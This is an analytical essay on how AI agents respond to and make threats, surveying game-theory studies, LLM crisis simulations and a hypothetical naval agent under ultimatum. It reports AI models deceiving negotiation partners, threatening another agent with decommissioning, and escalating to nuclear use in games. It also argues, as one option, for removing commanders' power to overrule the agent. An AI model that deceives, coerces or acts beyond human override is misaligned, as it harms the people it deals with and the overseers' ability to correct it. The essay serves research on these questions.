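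The students gained nothing by resisting, since the programs never changed. But anyone choosing a program to play against such people would do better with a generous one. A similar reluctance to cooperate could therefore protect people whose opponents adapt, even if no student was trying to deter anyone.

This protection weakens when a coercer has something else to gain. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which human players could earn a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. Partners punished extortionate players by defecting, and the extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous players did in a version without the bonus. But the bonus more than made up for the difference, and the extortionate players did not become more cooperative. A coercer could similarly carry out a threat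 against an agent that won't concede in order to impress others.

Unequal power can also make extortion profitable. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that extortionate players in a stronger position averaged 27.1 cents, while their partners got 16.1 cents. Players in the same stronger position who did not extort averaged 22.1 cents. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people often tried extortion but succeeded only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

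### Making extortion unprofitable

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed Press and Dyson's question. They looked for fixed strategies, which they called "unbending", that would make an adapting extortioner earn less the more it demanded.

One such strategy always cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round. It cooperates with probability 0.3 if it alone cooperated, 0.8 if it alone defected, and 0.2 if both defected. By the same kind of averaging as before, these probabilities keep the target's score twice as far below 3 as the coercer's. The coercer's strategy fixes the ratio of the two surpluses, so the two rules together determine both scores.

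| Extortion factor | Scores if the target always cooperates (coercer, target) | Scores if the target is unbending (coercer, target) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a fair split | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

A coercer gains by demanding more from a target that always cooperates, but demanding more from the unbending target lowers the coercer's own score. A coercer that learns from its score will therefore reduce its demand until the split is fair. This works even though the unbending target never outscores the coercer.

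If the coercer does not adapt, an unbending strategy only hurts the target. At an extortion factor of 3, the target gets 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it would get by cooperating fully. The outcome therefore depends on which side adapts. A target can learn to submit, or a coercer can learn to be fair, when the other side keeps its strategy fixed.

Chen and Fu also modelled cases in which the two sides adapt at different speeds, and found that unbending players could enforce fairness even while learning quickly, provided they stayed partly unbending. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that unbending players made cooperation much more resilient in simulated populations, even when extortioners increased their demands.

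### Language models that steer each other

Opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how another agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, first tried it with language models, using two copies of a small Google model. One copy was an ordinary learner, which was updated after every 20 rounds to increase its own score. The other, the shaper, was updated only after the learner had gone through five such updates, so its training could reward actions that raised its score later by changing what the learner did.

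Two ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting and got 1 each. When a shaper faced an ordinary learner, the shaper got 3.96 and the learner got 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, then gradually cooperated less while the learner kept cooperating. The learner would have got ten times as much by never cooperating, so it did worse than a zero-determinant extortioner could have made it do.

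The results for chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other, are closer to compellence. When two ordinary learners played, one always ended up driving straight while the other swerved, but either could come out ahead. The shaper drove straight much more often from early in training, and the learner learned to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried learners with different starting habits. Even learners that began by driving straight about 75% of the time scored only 1.05, against the shaper's 2.95, so an initial tendency to stand firm gave them almost no protection once training continued. The same technique can also benefit both players. In a game where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, a shaper raised both players' average scores from 1.30 to 3.96.

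Ending an agent's training before deployment may not protect it, because a language model can still adapt to what it has seen so far in a conversation without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether in-context learning leaves an agent open to extortion. They used small networks that process sequences, as language models do, but only played the prisoner's dilemma.

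Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against many simple opponents, until it could work out within a single game how best to respond to each one. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which kept adapting within each game in ways that benefited its opponent. When they trained two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained against a mixture of simple opponents and other learners also learned to cooperate. If the agents were told at the start whom they were facing, or trained only against other learners, they ended up defecting.

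A coercer may not need to practise on its target first. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to explore how opponents behave and then exploit them, and the skill carried over to opponents the agents had not met in training.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied a negotiation game in which two players exchange messages and then propose how to split some coins. The coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, and private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values them more. A small model trained to increase its own score learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers ran with little reasoning and did not train. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and therefore that it valued the coins more, and the larger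 model accepted this. Preventing an agent from learning from a coercer therefore does not protect it if its existing behaviour is easy to exploit.

The same researchers trained other agents with a method called Advantage Alignment. The training reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other player when it has done worse. The resulting agents cooperated with each other, punished greedy proposals and resumed cooperating when the other player did. A new learner that trained against one of them could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

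| Pairing in the coin game | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| An agent trained to maximise the total, against a greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| An Advantage Alignment agent against a greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different family of models failed. In all these experiments, the coercer could apply pressure only through its choice of moves in a small game. The experiments show that training can create or remove resistance to exploitation, but none tested an explicit ultimatum backed by a large punishment.

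### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested explicit threats, but they aimed to redirect the threats, not to stop models from yielding. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally expensive threat against their principal.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its business directory. Each scenario came with three alternative threats:

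- An ordinary threat harms the principal. The company says it will pay to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
- A surrogate threat costs the coercer the same amount but does no harm. The company says it will burn its own money.
- A pointless threat concerns something that neither the principal nor the agent has any reason to care about, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

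The model had to choose whether to give in, and the researchers normally sampled 20 answers for each threat to estimate how often it would.

Preliminary tests revealed two problems. Some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat, which would have made the experiment trivial, since such models already treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. Other models gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as frequently as to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this reflects the text the models learned from. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the victim probably has some reason to fear that.

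The researchers therefore wrote prompts that made the models yield to some ordinary threats and told them to ignore pointless ones. The main results show how well each method copied this behaviour, but give little evidence of what the models would do without such instructions.

They compared four methods:

1. **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning**, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
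3. **A three-step procedure** had the model detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not know at the last step that the real threat was harmless.
4. **The three-step procedure with fine-tuning** added special training for the rewriting step.

For each scenario, the researchers measured success by the squared difference between the probability that the original model would yield to the ordinary threat and the probability that the modified model would yield to the surrogate. For example, probabilities of 50% and 40% would give 0.01. The researchers averaged the squared differences over the scenarios and corrected for the small number of answers they had sampled.

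Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The single prompt did much worse. One exception was GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

A surrogate goal should not affect anything else the agent does, so Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the models in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Neither method had much effect on scores in tests of general ability, but the single prompt noticeably lowered some models' scores. Overall, the researchers favoured the three-step procedure.

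Even a small difference in how often the agent yields to the two kinds of threat would matter to a coercer. If the agent in the patrol example yielded to 50% of threats against the boats but only 47% of threats to burn money, the designer would have to cut the cost of the surrogate threat from 4 to about 3.2 to make it as attractive to the coercer as the threat against the boats.

The experiment had no live coercers, so it did not test whether anyone would believe in the surrogate goal and switch threats. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent might negotiate or prepare a defence. The study appeared in 2026 but used models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Much more capable models have since replaced them and may respond to threats differently.

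### A habit of refusing

Oesterheld and colleagues said it was unclear whether the models that never gave in during the preliminary tests were behaving reasonably. A model might have learned to refuse anything that sounds like blackmail without considering why the coercer is making the threat. A threat-resistant policy should instead depend on whether refusal would give coercers a reason not to make such threats.

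Two agents that both refuse the original ultimatum in the patrol example could still differ in this way. If the coercer wants the channel clear, an agent with a fixed habit of refusing loses its boats, while one that considers the coercer's motives withdraws. If the coercer instead disguises the original threat as a polite safety notice, an agent that refuses only hostile language may withdraw, while one that considers motives will still refuse. To tell the agents apart, a tester would have to change the coercer's payoffs and the wording of the message one at a time.

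A habit can still deter coercers. The students in Hilbe's study cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% otherwise, and this simple reciprocity was enough to make extortion less profitable than generosity. Chen and Fu's unbending strategies also depend only on the last round and involve no reasoning about the opponent. They work because the coercer can learn from the results. A habit of refusing may also be easier for coercers to recognise than a policy that depends on the agent's judgement of their motives.

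But an agent that refuses out of habit loses more than one that considers the coercer's motives. Suppose 20% of coercers want the channel clear, and the other 80% want only a concession and can read the agent's policy perfectly. An agent that refuses everyone loses 6 on average, while one that correctly distinguishes the two kinds of coercer loses 2.

To teach an agent to make that distinction, developers would have to train it against both kinds of coercer and give it evidence about their motives. The coercers would also need to learn the agent's policy before deciding whether to make a threat, and the agent's reward would have to count the encounters in which they decided not to. Otherwise, training would again reward the agent for giving in. Once the agent could make the distinction, coercers that want only a concession would have an incentive to pretend they want the channel, so the training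 would need to include some that pretend.

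## How language models respond to threats in simulated crises

Researchers have also begun to measure how existing language models respond to threats without special training. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which the models almost never yielded under pressure. The rules of the game gave them other reasons not to yield, so the result is not clear evidence that they resist compellence.

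### Payne's tournament

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a far larger army.

Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which stated its intended action, and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn.

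The models picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these were concessions. Another, "Return to Start Line", sent all forces back to where they had been before the crisis. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a wider gap between the two actions meant a larger gain. A big enough lead ended the game, and if time ran out first, the side with more territory won.

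Nuclear pressure seldom made an opponent de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to using them. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those at or above the threshold for tactical nuclear use. A separate count in his appendix gives a lower rate for actions at or above that threshold, 4 out of 28 (14%). The models also issued 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated after 77 of them (27%).

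No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Payne concludes that the models sometimes reduced their violence but never accommodated an opponent or withdrew. That conclusion depends partly on how he classified the actions. The models chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, which would have satisfied a coercer that had demanded a return to pre-crisis positions. Not every such choice was a response to pressure, however, since Claude opened one game with it.

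### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum, and twelve had a limit of 12 to 20 turns. The table gives wins and losses, excluding games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four. In games with a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75%. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind and had no more turns to recover. It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

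This matters for compellence because, as Schelling argued, a compellent demand needs a deadline. The deadlines in the tournament differed from an ultimatum because the scenario set them and a side that was behind could not avoid defeat by complying. But with either kind of deadline, the target knows when it can no longer wait. In the patrol example, the agent can only withdraw or refuse, but a real agent ordered to withdraw its boats by noon might instead attack the coercer's ships just before then.

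A deadline can also make an agent's past behaviour a poor guide to what it will do. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, and Gemini took GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings for bluffs. GPT-5.2 then chose to launch several nuclear strikes, and one of the game's random accidents escalated them into all-out nuclear war. A coercer that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have made the same mistake as Gemini.

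However, Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in the balance of power, while some of the games with deadlines had much more alarming instructions. One told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another said that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. He argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make deadlines the likelier cause, though GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against other models.

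### What the refusals show

A threat-resistant agent in the patrol example can refuse the threat just by leaving the boats where they are. The models in the tournament often went further and answered a threat with a larger threat or an attack. An agent that does this has started coercing its opponent and may cause the harm its principal wanted to avoid.

The scoring gives a simpler explanation for the refusals. A model that conceded while its opponent escalated lost territory, and losing enough territory meant losing the game. Nuclear attacks destroyed military forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the result. A model playing to win therefore had little to gain by giving in, whatever decision theory it followed. The rules also discounted threats made before either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory at that stage than a threat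 against military forces.

Much of the pressure was not coercion in Schelling's sense either. A side that used nuclear escalation in the tournament took territory whether or not its opponent agreed to anything, so the attack was closer to brute force, though Payne describes it as compellence because it gained territory without making opponents back down. The escalating side would have had the same reason to attack an opponent that could not respond to threats at all, so a policy of refusing threats would not have deterred it.

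The instructions also encouraged pride. The technologically stronger state had a young leader who was "acutely aware of the need to project strength", and the other state's leader had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. In one scenario, allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. In another, a declining power that backed down would face challenges worldwide.

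Playing that declining power, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, every rival would see that "sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This resembles the argument for refusing threats, because it assumes that conceding to one coercer invites others. But the game contained no other rivals, and the prompt had introduced the idea that they were watching. A tester would have to remove that idea from the prompt and see whether Claude still refused to find out whether it had its own policy of refusing threats.

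Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they believe any concession would ruin their reputation. The tournament results do not show which explanation is right, or whether the models were just following the scoring rules.

### Why compliance was hard to measure

The 25% and 27% figures are hard to interpret because both sides move at the same time. If one side threatens to sink the other's boats unless they leave, the target has already chosen its action for that turn by the time it sees the threat. On its next turn, the target may be responding to the threat, to the attack that came with it, or to a change in the territorial balance.

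Payne's measure also tracks whether the opponent de-escalated, which is different from whether it met the demand. A side that went from using a nuclear weapon to threatening to use one had de-escalated, but it might have kept all the land it was told to leave. Many of the threats were deterrent, such as GPT-5.2's warning that it would respond if its opponent advanced further. An opponent that stayed where it was after such a warning would have complied, but the measure would count the threat as a failure because the opponent had not de-escalated.

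The credibility of the threats made surprisingly little difference to whether opponents de-escalated. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude issued only 34 and followed through more reliably. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. One possible reason is that many of the de-escalations had nothing to do with the threats. Checking this would require knowing how often opponents de-escalated after turns without threats.

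For the same reasons, these percentages are not comparable to Sechser's 41.4% success rate for compellent threats between states, which measures how often the target complied with the stated demands.

### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country was making the decision and how the scenario described the danger. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. About half the scenarios concerned escalation, and in these the model recommended one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

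The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers on escalation, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. In Payne's tournament, 95% of games reached the tactical nuclear threshold. The two results are closer than these percentages suggest, because each game contained dozens of decisions and only one had to cross the threshold.

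The benchmark shows more about whether models will make threats than about whether they will yield to them. An agent that quietly withdraws its boats and one that quietly leaves them in place could both choose "no escalation", and the list had no option for bargaining. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it for 12 of 64 answers on escalation. The alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

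The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72% of the questions, and DeepSeek was the least consistent, with 25%.

This instability would be a problem for a threat-resistant agent. A model whose answers vary from run to run yields with a probability that nobody chose, unlike an agent designed to yield 28% of the time. A coercer can also keep repeating its ultimatum until the model gives in.

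The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording did. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since a quarter of the answers for China in the "None of the above" sample mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. When sentences were added that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and did not fall significantly for any.

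*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a larger framing effect in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In a game about sovereignty over Greenland, their overall escalation rate rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the prompt primed them for coercion. All eight models escalated more, though Opus 4.7 changed very little. A model's apparent firmness in such a game may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

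### Models that threaten other models

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, published in November 2026, Smith, Guo and colleagues tested one AI agent's attempts to coerce another into a particular concession. Two agents negotiated a meeting time for their respective users. One was told to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion, and in the coercion version it also had tools to penalize the other agent. The researchers ran each pairing of six influencing models and three targets 100 times under each instruction. When the influencing agent negotiated fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs.

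| Instruction to the first agent | Preferred slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Agents told to coerce usually either won outright or ended up with nothing. The researchers scored the preferred slot as 1, an acceptable compromise as 0.5 and no deal as 0. On this scale, the coercing agents averaged about 0.54, only slightly more than the 0.5 they would have scored by settling for a compromise every time. Coercion improved the first agent's average score in nine of the eighteen pairings and reduced it in seven.

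Most of the failed negotiations involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding, and the other agent tended to hold out for more, so no meeting took place. This resembles the bargaining models in which both sides have committed themselves. Refusal made coercion unprofitable in many of these pairings. However, the coercing agents could not learn from one negotiation before starting the next, so refusal did not prevent the coercion or spare the target the losses from a failed negotiation.

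The results do not isolate the effect of threats. Two of the six influencing models were Claude models, which almost never made threats even when told to coerce. Models using only persuasion also won the preferred slot in over a third of runs, so some of the concessions may have been to argument or stubbornness. The coercion runs were limited to 8 turns instead of 12, which probably made failure more common. In other settings, where one agent reviewed another's work, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception, and reviewers that rejected a request after a threat usually identified the threat and disregarded it.

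*Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* (Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI managers behave as the coercer. It placed six models in an office where each depended on another AI worker, Atlas, for a simple task. Atlas always politely declined. The model could apply more pressure, report honestly that the task had failed, or claim that someone had completed it. It had no instructions to use pressure, and it had been informed that Atlas would be decommissioned for failing to perform.

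The four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while the two Anthropic models did so in 1 of 60. In a version where the models could not see the researchers' scale for grading pressure, the four made existential threats more often as Atlas's managers (166 of 240 conversations) than as its peers (109 of 240). Gemini and DeepSeek made such threats in every conversation even when Atlas had a genuine scheduling conflict.

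Because Atlas never complied, the experiment cannot show whether threats work, but it does show that refusal alone doesn't always stop them. The models lost nothing by threatening Atlas, much as a ransomware gang loses almost nothing when a victim doesn't pay. Each conversation also started fresh, so the models never began one already knowing that Atlas would refuse. DeepSeek did sometimes return to polite requests late in long conversations, after its threats had failed.

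An instruction not to coerce eliminated existential threats in all six models. Oesterheld and colleagues used prompts to make models yield to some threats, so the target's behavior seems similarly easy to change. To predict how an AI agent will respond, a coercer therefore needs to know the agent's instructions as well as its model.

### Which decision theory models endorse

If models accepted the argument that a rational agent ignores extortion, they might refuse threats without being told to. The Decision Theory Benchmark, or DTBench, tests how well models understand the arguments involved. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do, such as when it and a copy of itself both face a choice. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40%. The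 other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two when a predictor has already filled them.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group of questions correctly. They leave the attitude questions out of their index of reasoning ability. A model can work out what functional decision theory recommends in a blackmail case without intending to follow it.

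When asked which decision theory is correct, two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials. But training can weaken this preference. When researchers trained another model, Kimi K2.6, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, it learned to defect and became 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. The training rewarded each attempt for beating the other attempts, so defecting led to a higher reward, even though the copies would all have done better by cooperating.

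The attitude questions are a poor guide to how a model would respond to blackmail. They mainly separate causal from evidential decision theory, and functional decision theory mostly gives the same answers as evidential decision theory. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail, evidential decision theory recommends paying the blackmailer, while functional decision theory recommends refusing. A model could therefore give the evidential answer to every attitude question and still pay.

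### The missing experiment

All these studies cover what happens after a threat or crisis has begun, but a policy of refusal is supposed to work earlier, by deterring coercers from making threats. To test this effect, researchers would have to put the same demand to agents with and without a known policy of refusal, using coercers that can learn which kind of agent they face.

The patrol example could serve as the game. A coercer would meet a series of agents, some that always withdraw their boats, some that always refuse, and some that yield 28% of the time. Before deciding whether to threaten an agent, the coercer could study its record or question a copy of it. The coercer would commit itself to any threat before the agent answered. In a comparison group, the researchers would hide the agents' policies, so that any difference between the groups in the number of threats would come from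 the coercers' knowledge of those policies.

The main result would be how many threats each kind of agent received across all encounters, including those in which the coercer chose not to make a threat. With the patrol example's payoffs, always refusing would be better for an agent than always withdrawing only if it led to less than a third as many threats.

Some encounters should include a polite request to withdraw without a threat, to measure how often agents withdraw for reasons other than a threat. Others should involve coercers that want the channel clear. The coercers would also need to keep learning over hundreds of encounters, because they might stop threatening the agents that refuse, or find wording that makes those agents withdraw.

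## Compelling a military force run by a threat-resistant agent

Suppose a navy puts an AI agent in command of its patrol boats and gives it a policy of refusing every threat. A coercer assesses that policy and decides whether to commit to sinking the boats. If it commits, it sends an ultimatum that expires at noon. The agent answers, and at noon the coercer either sinks the boats or drops the matter.

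This crisis is hypothetical. Militaries have fielded weapons that act on their own, such as Russia's V2U munition, which can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). But such a munition chooses only what to hit, not whether its government should give up a stretch of water.

### Four versions of the crisis

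The outcome depends on what the coercer knows, how it has bound itself and whether anyone can overrule the agent.

| Version | Does the coercer make the threat? | Does it sink the boats? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coercer knows the agent will refuse | No | No | Nobody |
| The coercer does not know | Yes, unless it thinks refusal is very likely | Yes | The principal loses 30 and the coercer 4 |
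| The coercer has also automated the punishment | Only if it switches the system on before learning the policy | Yes, and nobody can stop it | The principal loses 30 and the coercer at least 4 |
| Commanders can overrule the agent | Yes, if they are likely enough to concede | Only if they hold firm | The principal loses 10 or 30 |

A coercer that wants only a concession, and knows the agent will refuse, makes no threat, and the patrols continue. But the navy can't tell whether its policy deterred the coercer or the coercer was never interested in making a threat, so it may later scrap a policy that was working.

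A coercer that doesn't know the policy has to guess whether the agent will refuse. If it puts the chance of refusal at one half or less, it binds itself with the deposit of 6 and sends the ultimatum. The agent refuses, and because of the deposit the coercer sinks the boats even though it now knows it guessed wrong. Any benefit from refusing comes later, when other coercers hear what happened. If several navies use the same agent, the first one threatened loses its boats, and the others benefit because coercers have learned that the agent refuses.

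Automating the punishment makes such a mistake harder to undo. Suppose that at eleven o'clock an ally of the target announces sanctions that would raise the coercer's cost of sinking the boats from 4 to 12. A coercer that had only made a deposit of 6 would forfeit it and leave the boats alone. An automated system that nobody can recall would sink them anyway, leaving both sides worse off than if the coercer could still choose.

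Automation also affects what the coercer can promise. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy can make a threat more credible if the threatener can show the other side what its systems will do, though secrecy and the opacity of AI make that difficult. But autonomy may ruin reassurance, because the target needs to know that somebody can call off the punishment if it complies. Even doubt about this may remove its reason to comply. In the patrol example, complying is no better than refusing once the chance that the system fires on departing boats reaches two thirds.

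If the agent defends its boats, the two systems may also start responding to each other, and the damage may spread. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes analysts' fear that fast autonomous weapons could cause "flash wars" that neither side intended. In Payne's simulated crises, high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of deterring it, although his scoring itself rewarded escalation.

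### Who can overrule the agent

Now suppose that commanders ashore can overrule the agent before noon. If the probability that they would concede is above 2/7, the same threshold as for an agent that yields at random, the coercer can again expect to gain from the threat. The agent's policy no longer matters much, because the coercer can pressure the people above the agent. The coercer can send the ultimatum to the capital, time it for the week before an election, or threaten something that ministers care about and the agent does not control.

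Commanders who consider only the consequences of each answer will concede to every threat the adversary is committed to carrying out. If these commanders can override the agent's refusals, the force is as easy to compel as one with no policy of refusing threats.

The damage does not rise steadily as the commanders become more willing to concede. Suppose that 10% of coercers threaten everyone, and the rest know how the commanders behave and threaten them only when they expect to gain from it.

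| Commanders' chance of conceding | Share of encounters in which the boats are lost | Principal's average loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 10% | 3 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 |

Commanders who concede 25% of the time do slightly better than having no override, because they save some of the boats without attracting new threats. If they concede 30% of the time, every coercer makes a threat and most carry it out. Real coercers could not tell 25% from 30%, so threats would increase less abruptly. But indecisive commanders are still worse for the principal than commanders who always concede, because they attract just as many threats and also lose boats when they refuse.

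The override also changes which deadline suits the coercer. Suppose commanders concede in 60% of the cases where they reach a decision, but reach one within two hours only 40% of the time. A two-hour ultimatum then has a 24% chance of winning a concession, which is too low to make it worthwhile. If they reach a decision within two days 90% of the time, the chance rises to 54%, and the coercer expects to gain about 3.6. The coercer should therefore give the commanders plenty of time to decide. The navy could respond by imposing a waiting period on any order to withdraw. The coercer could then extend its deadline again, but this would give the target time to bring up reinforcements or find allies.

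The main reason to keep the override is that the agent might make a mistake. It might take a notice that the coercer is about to clear the channel for a bluff, trust a forged message, or defend a boundary that its own government has given up. Some losses may also be too large for any policy of deterrence to justify. With no override, the principal in the table loses 3 per encounter, compared with 10 if its commanders always concede. But if the agent's refusal also led to the loss of a fleet worth 3,000 in more than about one encounter in 430, the principal would lose less with commanders who always concede.

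An adversary may even try to provoke a force into a disastrous mistake, since it would then not need the force to concede anything. In a June 2026 letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into harming allies or civilians, because the United States could lose access to foreign bases after such an incident.

The argument for removing commanders' power to override the agent is that they are likely to use it when the agent most needs to refuse a threat. Allowing them to intervene only to correct errors does not solve this, because a commander who wants to concede can call the refusal an error, and may sincerely believe it. The navy would also have to remove the power openly, because a commitment cannot deter adversaries who don't know about it.

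One compromise is to let commanders order the agent to hold fire at any time, but not let them order the boats out of the zone while an ultimatum is pending. Commanders could then stop the agent from attacking the wrong ship without giving the coercer a way to force a withdrawal. They still could not rescue boats that the agent was wrong to leave in the zone. This problem is unavoidable in the patrol example, because recalling the boats would correct the error but would also concede what the coercer demanded.

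When a threat is against a few uncrewed boats, a mistaken refusal does limited damage, so a binding commitment to refuse that coercers can verify may be worth the risk. When a mistaken refusal could lose a fleet or start a war, the case for an exception that allows the agent to concede is much stronger, even though the exception encourages coercers to make bigger threats.

### What a coercer can still do

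Refusal works because a coercer needs the target's cooperation. A coercer that can do without it has other options.

The coercer can take what it wants by force. Suppose it could jam the boats' controls and tow them away at a cost of 7, and that this would give it the open water, worth 10. It would gain 3 without anyone's permission. Seizure may be more tempting when the boats have no crews, since nobody dies. The arguments for refusing threats don't address this option, and a policy of refusal may even encourage it. If the agent yields to threats, the coercer can get the full 10 with a threat and has no reason to spend 7 on a seizure, but if the agent refuses, seizure is the better choice. Only the ability to defend the boats makes seizure less attractive.

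**Offers** can also still work, because an agent that refuses threats can accept a good bargain. With the original figures, no bargain would benefit both sides, since the target would lose exactly as much by withdrawing as the coercer would gain. If the waters were worth 16 to the coercer, any payment between 10 and 16 would leave both sides better off. A refusal policy may therefore lead some coercers to pay instead of threaten, but only those that value the concession more than the target does. However, paying might encourage the target to send patrols to other waters in the hope of being paid to remove them.

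Better assurances help only if someone on the target's side weighs the options. Suppose commanders who can override the agent think there is a 40% chance that the coercer will sink the boats if they refuse, for an expected loss of 12. Conceding would cost 10, and they see a 40% chance that it would bring a second demand costing another 10. Conceding then has an expected cost of 14, so they refuse. If a third country's guarantee reduced the chance of a second demand to 10%, the expected cost of conceding would fall to 11 and they would withdraw. The guarantee would not change the decision of an agent that always refuses.

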